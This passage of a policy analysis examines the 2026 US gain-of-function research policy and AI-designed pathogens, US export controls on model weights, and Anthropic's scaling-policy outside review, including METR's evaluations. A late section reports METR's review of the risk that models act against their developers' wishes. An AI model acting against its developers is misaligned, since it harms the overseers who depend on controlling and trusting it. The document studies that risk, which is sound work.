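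The definition of a risk mitigation plan is hard to reconcile with the rest of the process. The plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place, and must include safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on laboratory access. This is reasonable for research that might become prohibited. But the definition adds that the plan is not a means of allowing DGOF "or potential DGOF research", although the ITPRB may recommend potential DGOF research. Read strictly, this would require scientists to alter a project until the risk was negligible, while a looser reading would let them keep some risk and stop if the DGOF outcome began to appear. Guidance from funding agencies will have to settle which reading is right.

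### Stopping work, penalties and audits

After a negative attestation, the investigator must keep evaluating the research as it goes on. If the work turns out to be potential DGOF, they must halt it, analyse the risks with the committee and inform the funding agency. If it may be actual DGOF, they must stop immediately and notify the committee, the institution's contact and the agency within 24 hours. In the tuberculosis example, the 24 hours might start when one of the thirty strains kills mice unusually fast.

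A scientist who fails to "recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply to honest mistakes as well as lies. The institution may also be liable for its researchers' actions. Future awards are to make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. This is the language of the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets insiders sue on the government's behalf.

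These penalties give researchers a reason to refer doubtful work, but the process discourages them, because a positive attestation means two rounds of analysis and perhaps three months of waiting, with no promise of a grant. Which incentive is stronger will depend largely on whether anyone checks the negative attestations. The ITPRB "may" randomly audit up to 25 per cent of them each year, but there is no minimum, so it could audit none and still comply. This report later calculates how many audits it would take to find a rare missed case.

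### Where the computer ends and the laboratory begins

Two sentences of the U.S. Government policy matter most for AI research. The first applies the policy to any proposal to create or modify an agent that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF, even if the design came from a computer. The second states that purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Such research includes building models and software, and even using them "to design novel forms of biological agents".

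A team can therefore use federal money to train a model on viral proteins and have it design a virus that spreads more easily. The ban applies if the team then seeks a grant to make that virus, even though the design is the same.

Research that is "not prohibited" can still be subject to some of the policy's steps. The policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, and institutions with federal life-science funding must evaluate all such research. A computational team with a grant would presumably still have to sign an attestation. The team would normally attest that its work isn't DGOF, because DGOF is research "with a biological agent" and a sequence in a file can't cause an infection.

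The word "purely" will be harder to apply in laboratories where a model proposes variants, a robot makes and tests them, and the results go back into the model. That cycle is not purely computational, and the robot's work clearly comes under the policy, but it is less clear whether retraining the model on the results remains exempt. A team could also design a biological agent under a federal grant and have a privately funded laboratory make it, and then no federal proposal would include a plan to create anything.

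There are good reasons to exempt computational work from federal review. A virus that exists only as a design can't escape, and many designs fail when someone tries to make them, so reviewers who waited for the laboratory stage would have fewer and more serious cases to consider. The methods are also hard to separate by purpose. A model that predicts which mutations would let influenza evade immunity could help scientists choose a vaccine strain, but it could also point to a more dangerous virus. Applying outcome 2 to software would put much of this defensive work in doubt. Much of modern biology also involves computation, so a single review body could soon have more proposals than it could read.

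The main objection is that the laboratory check applies only to laboratories that the policy covers. Once a team publishes a design, it can't be recalled, and a group with no federal funding or in another country can make it. The laboratory is a real barrier when most designs fail, but as models improve and more designs succeed, the design accounts for more of the danger. Under the policy, an information hazard can be a significant consequence, but the DGOF definition counts it only when the research involves an actual agent.

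The policy bars federal money for any life-science research involving entities of concern, however harmless the research. The exception for these entities may only preserve that rule, so it doesn't establish that designs are dangerous by themselves.

On balance, the exemption is easier to defend for designing an agent than for releasing the design. A narrower rule could exempt work on a computer but require review before scientists published a design that would count as DGOF if someone built it. The current policy only suggests that journals consider closer scrutiny of papers on potential DGOF. OSTP is also to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but the group has no power to review projects. Regulators could also intervene elsewhere. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialized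 biological AI tools and the screening of DNA orders as separate subjects for regulation. A trigger could also depend on a model's capabilities or training data, which would avoid classifying each project as computational or not.

### Who pays for the laboratory work

The trigger is based on outcomes, but its consequences depend on how the experiment is funded. The table shows what happens to the same potential DGOF experiment in the United States under three funding arrangements.

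| Who pays, and where | What the institution must do | Does the ITPRB review it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A federal agency, at a university | Attest, then complete a full risk assessment and mitigation plan | Yes, before the agency decides on funding |
| A company, at a university that has federal life-science funds | Check the work against the same definitions and report it once a year | No |
| A company, in its own laboratory, with no federal funds | Nothing, though the government encourages equivalent checks | No |

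In the second case, the government might learn of an experiment only after it is over. The third carries no duty to report, although a company that ignores the encouragement may later find it harder to win federal grants and contracts. The policy states that stopping all DGOF research would take further legislation, and a working group of federal agencies is to explore options for privately funded work.

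Universities may have another reason to look at such experiments. NIH's existing guidelines require institutions to have a biosafety committee if they receive NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. These committees review nearly all research of that kind, mainly to make sure it is safely contained. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft replacement that would extend the rules to all biohazards and would cover privately funded research at any institution with NIH funding. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October. A biosafety committee is a local body, however, and its approval does not replace a recommendation from the ITPRB.

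### The projects suspended in 2025

The May 2025 executive order affected laboratories immediately. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend support for other dangerous gain-of-function work at least until a new policy took effect. NIH also required all award holders to review their ongoing research.

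虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site about the dispute over the new rules, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Some antibody studies also had to stop. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the antibody research had no direct connection to a pathogen.

Some of these referrals may have been justified. Tuberculosis researchers often deliberately grow drug-resistant bacteria, because the mutations that protect a bacterium can reveal how a drug works. That practice fits outcome 3 closely and could explain why so many of the projects concern tuberculosis. A resistant strain is also more worrying than an ordinary one. But if the reports about the antibody studies are right, at least some of the suspensions went beyond any sensible definition. NIH made these decisions a year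 before the government defined "has the potential", so they are a better guide to how officials behave under vague rules than to how officials will apply the new ones.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from a society of environmental journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the new policy's vague wording will make it harder to know which studies the government will fund. 虎嗅网 reports that one of them, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease.

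Lipsitch's criticism is the more persuasive of the two. The text doesn't show that its drafters meant to discourage research, and it expressly permits work on medical countermeasures. But it leaves so much to judgment that one agency could approve what another would ban. Some people will also avoid a field because they can't predict whether they will be allowed to finish their work, even if the drafters didn't intend that.

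### What should be in place by now

Counting from the policy's date of 20 July 2026, agencies had until 18 October to establish the ITPRB and until 17 November to issue guidance. The government's lists of entities of concern were also due on 17 November. Universities and other institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees and name their contacts.

These dates are open to dispute. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of US biological societies, says the White House released the policy on 28 July. Counting from then would move each deadline back by eight days. The policy's introduction also sets a limit of 180 days for the agencies' guidance, while its section on implementation sets 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, uses 120.

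According to the same notice, the suspension will end only when agencies have published their guidance and the review arrangements exist. Projects that NIH has flagged as potential DGOF can then go through the new process. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused. Both documents predate the October and November deadlines, so neither shows whether the agencies met them. A laboratory with a paused project should get written confirmation from its funder before restarting, since the suspension doesn't end just because a deadline has passed.

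### The capsid project in the laboratory

The policy doesn't prohibit the capsid project while it remains on a computer, however unusual the viral shells that the model designs. But there is an exception for entities of concern, which could matter for the foreign student. For the ban on international research, the policy defines "involving entities of concern" as research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. A student working in the US would not normally meet that definition, whatever their nationality. If the student spent a summer in a country of concern and kept training the model from there, the team could be doing prohibited research even though the code was the same.

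The laboratory stage is harder to judge. A better capsid for gene therapy often reaches a particular tissue, which resembles outcome 5, or avoids antibodies that patients already have, which resembles outcome 2. The team may be seeking exactly these effects. But to count as DGOF, the capsids must also be biological agents capable of harm, and the work must be able to cause serious consequences for society. Many gene therapies use capsids from adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease, and the finished particles can't reproduce. With that design, the investigator would have good grounds for a negative attestation. Capsids from a more harmful virus, or particles that could reproduce, would call for a referral.

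If a federal agency pays, the investigator has to sign the attestation, and the ITPRB might later audit it. If the company pays and the university does the work, the university must still check the designs against the definitions, but it has nothing to report if it decides the designs fall outside them. If the company makes the capsids in its own laboratory without federal funding, it does not have to check the designs. In all three cases, the biology policy would not require anyone to review the trained model before the partners shared it.

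## Deciding whether code, model weights or know-how needs an export licence

The biology policy doesn't restrict who can receive a trained model, but US export controls might. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Whether a team needs a licence depends on what it is sharing, who will receive it and sometimes what the recipient will do with it, and very little on how dangerous the research is.

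### Four questions, mostly answered by the owner

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR) calls deciding whether an item is subject to the EAR "the first step". If neither a team's item nor its activity is subject to the EAR, the team has no further duties under the EAR. The regulations generally cover items in the United States, US-made items anywhere and some foreign products made with US technology. Defence articles come under separate State Department rules.

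Next, the team asks whether the material is published or comes from fundamental research, because either can take it outside the EAR.

If the material is still covered, the team looks for its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the Commerce Control List. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which here means know-how rather than a machine or a program. Anything that fits no entry is classed as EAR99.

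Finally, the team checks whether the destination, recipient or use requires a licence. The same software might need a licence for China but not for Canada. Most EAR99 items need no licence, but even these can't go to a weapons programme or certain blocked companies.

The owner normally works through all four questions alone. An owner who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the item, and one who needs a licence must apply for it, but otherwise no official sees the decision. Classification is therefore an internal review, with outside review only at the end. It is also checked less closely than the biology policy's attestations, which the funding agency reads even when they are negative. If a company wrongly classifies an item as EAR99, the error may come to light only if Commerce investigates.

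### Published work and fundamental research

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting code or model weights for anyone to download would normally qualify. The exclusion also applies to manuscripts on their way to publication. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older set of official answers reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations, confirms that a scientist needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors.

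There are two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under control after publication, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018). The 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations adds files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The gun exception is an interesting precedent for AI because it covers a published file that is close to being the weapon itself. The same is arguably true of some biological designs, but the exception doesn't cover them.

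Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily share widely and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it.

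The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not everything used to produce them. Suppose a chip company lends a university an unpublished design tool that is on the control list. The researchers can publish their findings freely, but the tool is still controlled, and doing fundamental research doesn't entitle them to give it to a foreign visitor.

A team can also lose the exclusion by agreeing to certain contract terms. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they have not agreed to let a sponsor or the government approve publications, or to restrict who may join the team by citizenship. Stony Brook University gives a similar warning about publication restrictions. Sponsors may still check a draft for confidential information they supplied, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. A right to refuse publication goes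 beyond these allowances, and the lawyer who adds one may not realize that it affects which students can work on the project. A sponsor who asks for a team of US citizens, perhaps as a precaution, can also bring the results under rules that would not otherwise have applied.

A team that loses the exclusion has to go on to the ECCN, but it may still not need a licence. According to official answers printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), someone could need a licence to send a colleague abroad a copy of a doctoral thesis on listed technology if the thesis was not readily available in a library and the work was not fundamental research.

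### Sharing with a foreign colleague in the same building

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. US permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum protection don't count as foreign persons for this purpose.

A person can release controlled technology by showing or describing it, without handing over a file. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from an association of research universities, quotes an earlier version of the rules that counted both visual inspection and conversation as releases. A laboratory tour could therefore be an export if the visitor learned controlled technology from it. Two students in the same laboratory may face different restrictions because they hold different passports, even if neither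 plans to leave the country.

The table applies these rules to unpublished technology on the control list. Whether the team needs a licence for an export depends on the ECCN and the recipient's country.

| What the team does | Is it an export? |
| --- | --- |
| Emails the technology to a colleague in Toronto | Yes, to Canada |
| Explains it to a foreign student in a US laboratory | Yes, a deemed export to the student's country |
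| Explains it to a US permanent resident | No |
| Describes it in a manuscript for a foreign journal | No, if the team is free to publish and intends to |
| Lets someone abroad use software on a US server, without downloads, code or controlled know-how | No, in BIS's long-held view |

### The control on model weights that BIS never enforced

For 22 months the United States had an export control written specifically for AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the control, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025. It covered the weights of closed (unpublished) models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting the data did not.

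The rule required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for organisations headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories that stored the weights securely. BIS would presumptively deny applications for most other destinations. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. It placed no new limits on customers using a model over the internet.

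BIS wanted to control the most capable models, and it used compute, the number of operations used in training, as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on a model's size, data and compute, and a general consensus that more compute improves a model of a given design. Compute is also a practical measure because developers budget it before training starts, so a company could tell in advance whether its model would be covered, without running a capability evaluation.

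BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at about that threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier for non-experts. BIS also stressed that weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion could put a model permanently in a terrorist group's hands.

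BIS's own reasoning shows a weakness in the proxy. To explain why open models lagged behind, BIS pointed out that better algorithms let closed developers get more capability from the same compute. A fixed number of operations therefore represents more capability each year. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and promised to consider them. A later section covers ways to avoid a compute threshold.

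Open weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold, and judged that the benefits to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would need no licence under this entry. A company could also train open weights further with up to 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of the new threshold, and keep the result secret without needing a licence under this entry.

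Here too, developers could use published guidance to decide for themselves whether an exclusion applied, or they could ask BIS. The licence requirement for deemed exports did not apply to foreign staff employed by organisations headquartered in the United States or the allied countries. Without this exemption, many AI laboratories would have needed licences for their own foreign engineers.

### What happened to the rule, and what is left in December 2026

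On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that a replacement would come "in the future". The headline was premature because the entry stayed in the regulations. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent the White House a final rule on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. BIS had said it planned to use that rule to rescind parts of the 2025 framework.

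In May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. That summer, the regulations still contained a licence requirement that officials had been told not to enforce.

BIS removed 4E091 in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the repeal, lists the related provisions removed with it, including the rule on weights trained abroad and the definition of "model weights". The public can comment on the interim rule until 19 January 2027.

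No ECCN now specifically covers model weights. Closed weights are still subject to the EAR, like other unpublished material, but they will usually need a licence only for embargoed countries, blocked recipients or prohibited uses. A model might also fall under an older entry if its weights amount to listed technology, such as know-how for making a controlled item. It is unclear how much of this know-how the weights would have to contain, because those entries were not written with trained models in mind.

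The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has instead tightened its control of the hardware. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. One test for the most tightly controlled chips is a score of at least 4,800, and 2,500 chips with that score would reach the limit. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips.

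Chips are easier to police than weights, since officials can count them and smugglers have to move them physically. But the argument BIS made in 2025 about a single irreversible leak is no weaker now. The best defence of the repeal is that a licence requirement doesn't stop thieves, and that developers already guard closed weights because they are valuable. This defence works as long as a developer's commercial interest matches the public's. A company that wanted to store its best model in a poorly secured data centre abroad would no longer face a general requirement to ask the government first.

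### A trigger that follows the item and the recipient

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's classification on the control list (its ECCN) and the recipient's status. Purpose matters only for certain prohibited uses. Under 4E091, a closed model whose training compute met the threshold would have been covered even if its developer sold it only as a school tutor, while a small model built to design toxins would not have been, although it might be far more dangerous. The biology policy puts more weight on what the work could do, which reviewers have to predict.

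Outside review and export control also treat publication in opposite ways. A reviewer worried about misuse may advise a team not to publish. But under a note to section 734.8 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results that researchers decide to keep restricted can become subject to the EAR. A team that follows the reviewer's advice can therefore take on legal duties that it would have avoided by publishing everything. Similarly, under 4E091, a developer that expected BIS to refuse a licence for one customer in India could have published the weights to the whole world without needing permission.

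Excluding public material from export controls is reasonable because the controls are meant to keep things from particular countries and people, which is impossible once anyone can download them. But a finding that something is "not subject to the EAR" is no evidence that it is safe to release, since dangerous material is easiest to send abroad legally when it is already public.

### Sending material to a foreign reviewer

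Outside review can require an export licence, even when the reviewer has good intentions. If a US laboratory asks an expert in Switzerland to assess unpublished technology, sending the files is an export. Sharing them with an expert who works in Boston on a visa may be a deemed export.

The exemption for manuscripts depends on an intention to publish, so it may not apply when a team wants advice on whether to publish at all. If a team agrees in advance that a safety reviewer can veto publication on security grounds, that could count as accepting a restriction, and the project would then lose its fundamental-research exclusion before the reviewer had read anything. The problem is smaller if the reviewer only gives advice.

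If BIS had enforced 4E091, the reviewer's country would have mattered even more. A British institute that met the storage conditions could have received a covered model under the exception for allies. A Swiss university would have faced a presumption of refusal because the exception did not cover Switzerland.

One solution is to keep the model on a US server and let the reviewer use it from abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has historically not counted remote use of software as an export if the user can't download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrows this position for computing power above a high limit, but a typical safety test would stay far below it. Tests of dangerous knowledge remain difficult because the reviewer is trying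 to make the model reveal know-how that may itself be controlled. The laboratory should therefore classify both what it plans to send and what the reviewer might see before it chooses the reviewer.

### How Europe and Britain differ

The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 also relies on a list, but national authorities issue the licences. It has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so explaining controlled technology to a foreign student in Munich is not normally an export. Narrower rules cover technical assistance that could support weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses when it is given to visitors from outside the EU. Britain handles part of the problem through visas. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme screens many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects before they arrive.

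Both systems exempt published information, but their research exemption covers only "basic scientific research", which excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. This limit mattered in 2012, when the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending a paper to the US journal Science. The paper described one of the two ferret studies of bird flu that led to the US funding pause. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without ruling on whether the licence was needed. Under US rules, a manuscript meant for open publication needs no export licence, even if the journal is abroad.

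The European approach lets officials review dangerous results while they can still be withheld. But licensing officers may not be good judges of virology, and scientists in different member states may get different answers.

### The capsid project and the foreign student

If the university team keeps its freedom to publish and puts no citizenship limits on membership, the results of the capsid project should count as fundamental research, and the foreign student could see them without a licence. The existing model that the team adapts is a separate matter, because the company supplied it and may never publish it. No entry has specifically covered its weights since November, so the student can probably use them unless an embargo or a restriction on a named person or institution applies. If BIS had enforced 4E091 and the model had been large enough, the answer might have depended on whether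 the university "employed" the student or had only enrolled them.

The team has to classify its laboratory know-how separately. The control list includes certain dangerous viruses and the technology for producing them. Adeno-associated virus is not on the list, but if the team used a listed virus, it might need a licence before sharing unpublished production methods with the student.

If the company demanded a veto over publication, or the partners decided to keep the most worrying designs secret, the team would have to classify the restricted material before sharing it with the student. Taking it home on a laptop for the summer would be an ordinary export, so the team would have to check the rules for the student's home country before the student left.

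## When an AI company's own policy sends its work to outside reviewers

Export licensing depends mostly on the item and its recipient, while AI companies' own policies depend more on what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review in one narrow case, defined partly by a model's level of ability. In November 2026 the company announced that it had reached that level. It is still unclear whether the announcement obliges the company to call in a reviewer.

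### Two conditions for a compulsory review

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. At least one outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the company's conclusions. The standard is what a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important.

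The policy names who can decide the half about redactions: the chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees who can appoint directors). The judgment of any one of them appears to be enough. For the half about the model, the policy uses only the phrase "if we conclude", without naming who decides. Presumably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do, since they have the final word on risk assessments.

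Under a separate power added in April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report even if neither condition holds, but the review may be private.

The rule making outside review compulsory covers only some of Anthropic's capability thresholds, and it applies only to Risk Reports. Outside review is not compulsory when a model crosses the thresholds for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or for being able to sabotage the organisations relying on it. For example, if a model could stand in for one of the world's few leading weapons specialists, Anthropic would plan stronger safeguards, but it could assess them without an outsider. When Anthropic releases a much stronger model between Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but that analysis does not need outside review.

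The redaction condition is easier to defend, because an appointed reviewer adds less when any researcher can read nearly all of a report and criticize it.

### How Anthropic picks reviewers and what they see

Reviewers need experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities and should know how such tests can mislead. Neither reviewers nor their superiors can have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone who works there. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewers, which needs the Trust's approval.

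The policy is also meant to exclude reviewers who depend on the AI industry for their living. Its example is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This test is weak because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI companies would pass it.

A reviewer sees the full report, except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Several reviewers can divide the sections between them. They assess whether the report contains enough information and how good its reasoning is, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also comment on the redactions, including whether any are relevant to their disagreements. Their published criticism can include complaints about how Anthropic treated them, but not confidential information.

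However, the outside review comes after the company has made its decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report and decide what to do about development and release, then send the report to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so a critical review could appear more than a month after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but doesn't yet require it. The federal biology policy, by contrast, puts outside review before the funding decision.

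### What counts as automated AI research

One of the two ways a company can cross the research threshold is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend points to still faster progress. A steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

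The policy illustrates what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so the result is a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

This is much harder than it sounds if AI speeds up only the research. Computing power would still grow 3-fold, so better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3). A normal year of algorithmic progress brings a 3-fold gain, so the company would need three normal years of it in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

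Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra puts the required speed-up in algorithmic progress at 2 to 3 times. This progress takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and in a simple economic model where the two matter equally, it depends on the square root of each. With no extra computing power, a 2-fold speed-up would need 4 times the labour and a 3-fold speed-up 9 times. Cotra settles on about 10 times the labour, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster.

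In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times. The match with Cotra's estimate is striking, but that estimate is very uncertain and the staff answered with emoji reactions to messages. The calculation is more useful as a warning about surveys, because a company whose researchers feel five times faster may still be well short of doubling its rate of progress.

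### The August report

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, began reviewing Anthropic's claims about automated research before any rule required it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of that section of the February Risk Report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't show this. The company had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it based on the report alone. Anyone with the survey data could confirm the error METR found, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the data.

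The next Risk Report appeared in mid-August and covered models as of 15 July. These included "Model 2", which was apparently stronger than anything Anthropic had released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but this hardly counts as an outside opinion because Claude is the company's own model.

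Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the research threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company told the public AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This conclusion meant that outside review was not compulsory, however much of the report Anthropic had redacted.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Under the policy's illustrative figures, that would mean a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. METR suggested that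 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the doubt that mattered most for the trigger. Only someone who had read the private version could know about the omission.

### METR's reviews in October and November

METR published two reviews of the August report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October and covered the risk that models might act against their developers' wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that this risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They found the company's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

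The second review, on 5 November, was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have judged the risk correctly but been wrong about whether the models had met the trigger. This is possible because the company set the threshold as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

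On the same day, METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal benchmark scores, computing records and headcounts. It took no payment but used free tokens for Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

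Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3 times. Under the policy's illustrative figures, that range corresponds to yearly gains of 17-fold to 729-fold.

The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

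The choice of baseline makes these figures less reliable for judging whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, as METR thought possible, measuring from that period overstates the later increase. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, nevertheless reads it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of the central estimate, since the policy requires only a plausible link to automation, but the lower end of METR's range supports it less well.

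### What METR could see and publish

METR worked with Anthropic on different terms during these months, and the terms affect how much each publication is worth as outside review.

| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 September and 9 November: tests of two models before release | Remote access to the models, with some information from the company | Review and edit it; METR approved the final version of each |
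| 20 October: review of the misalignment section | The internal Risk Report alone | Veto publication or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
| 5 November: review of the automated-research section, and the study of acceleration | The private Risk Report, internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release, and said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its work on Claude Mythos 5.2 was similar. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research, which is relevant to the first way of crossing the threshold. But it made that judgment in September, before it had finished studying the second way.

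METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its November study, but Anthropic decided what evidence the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

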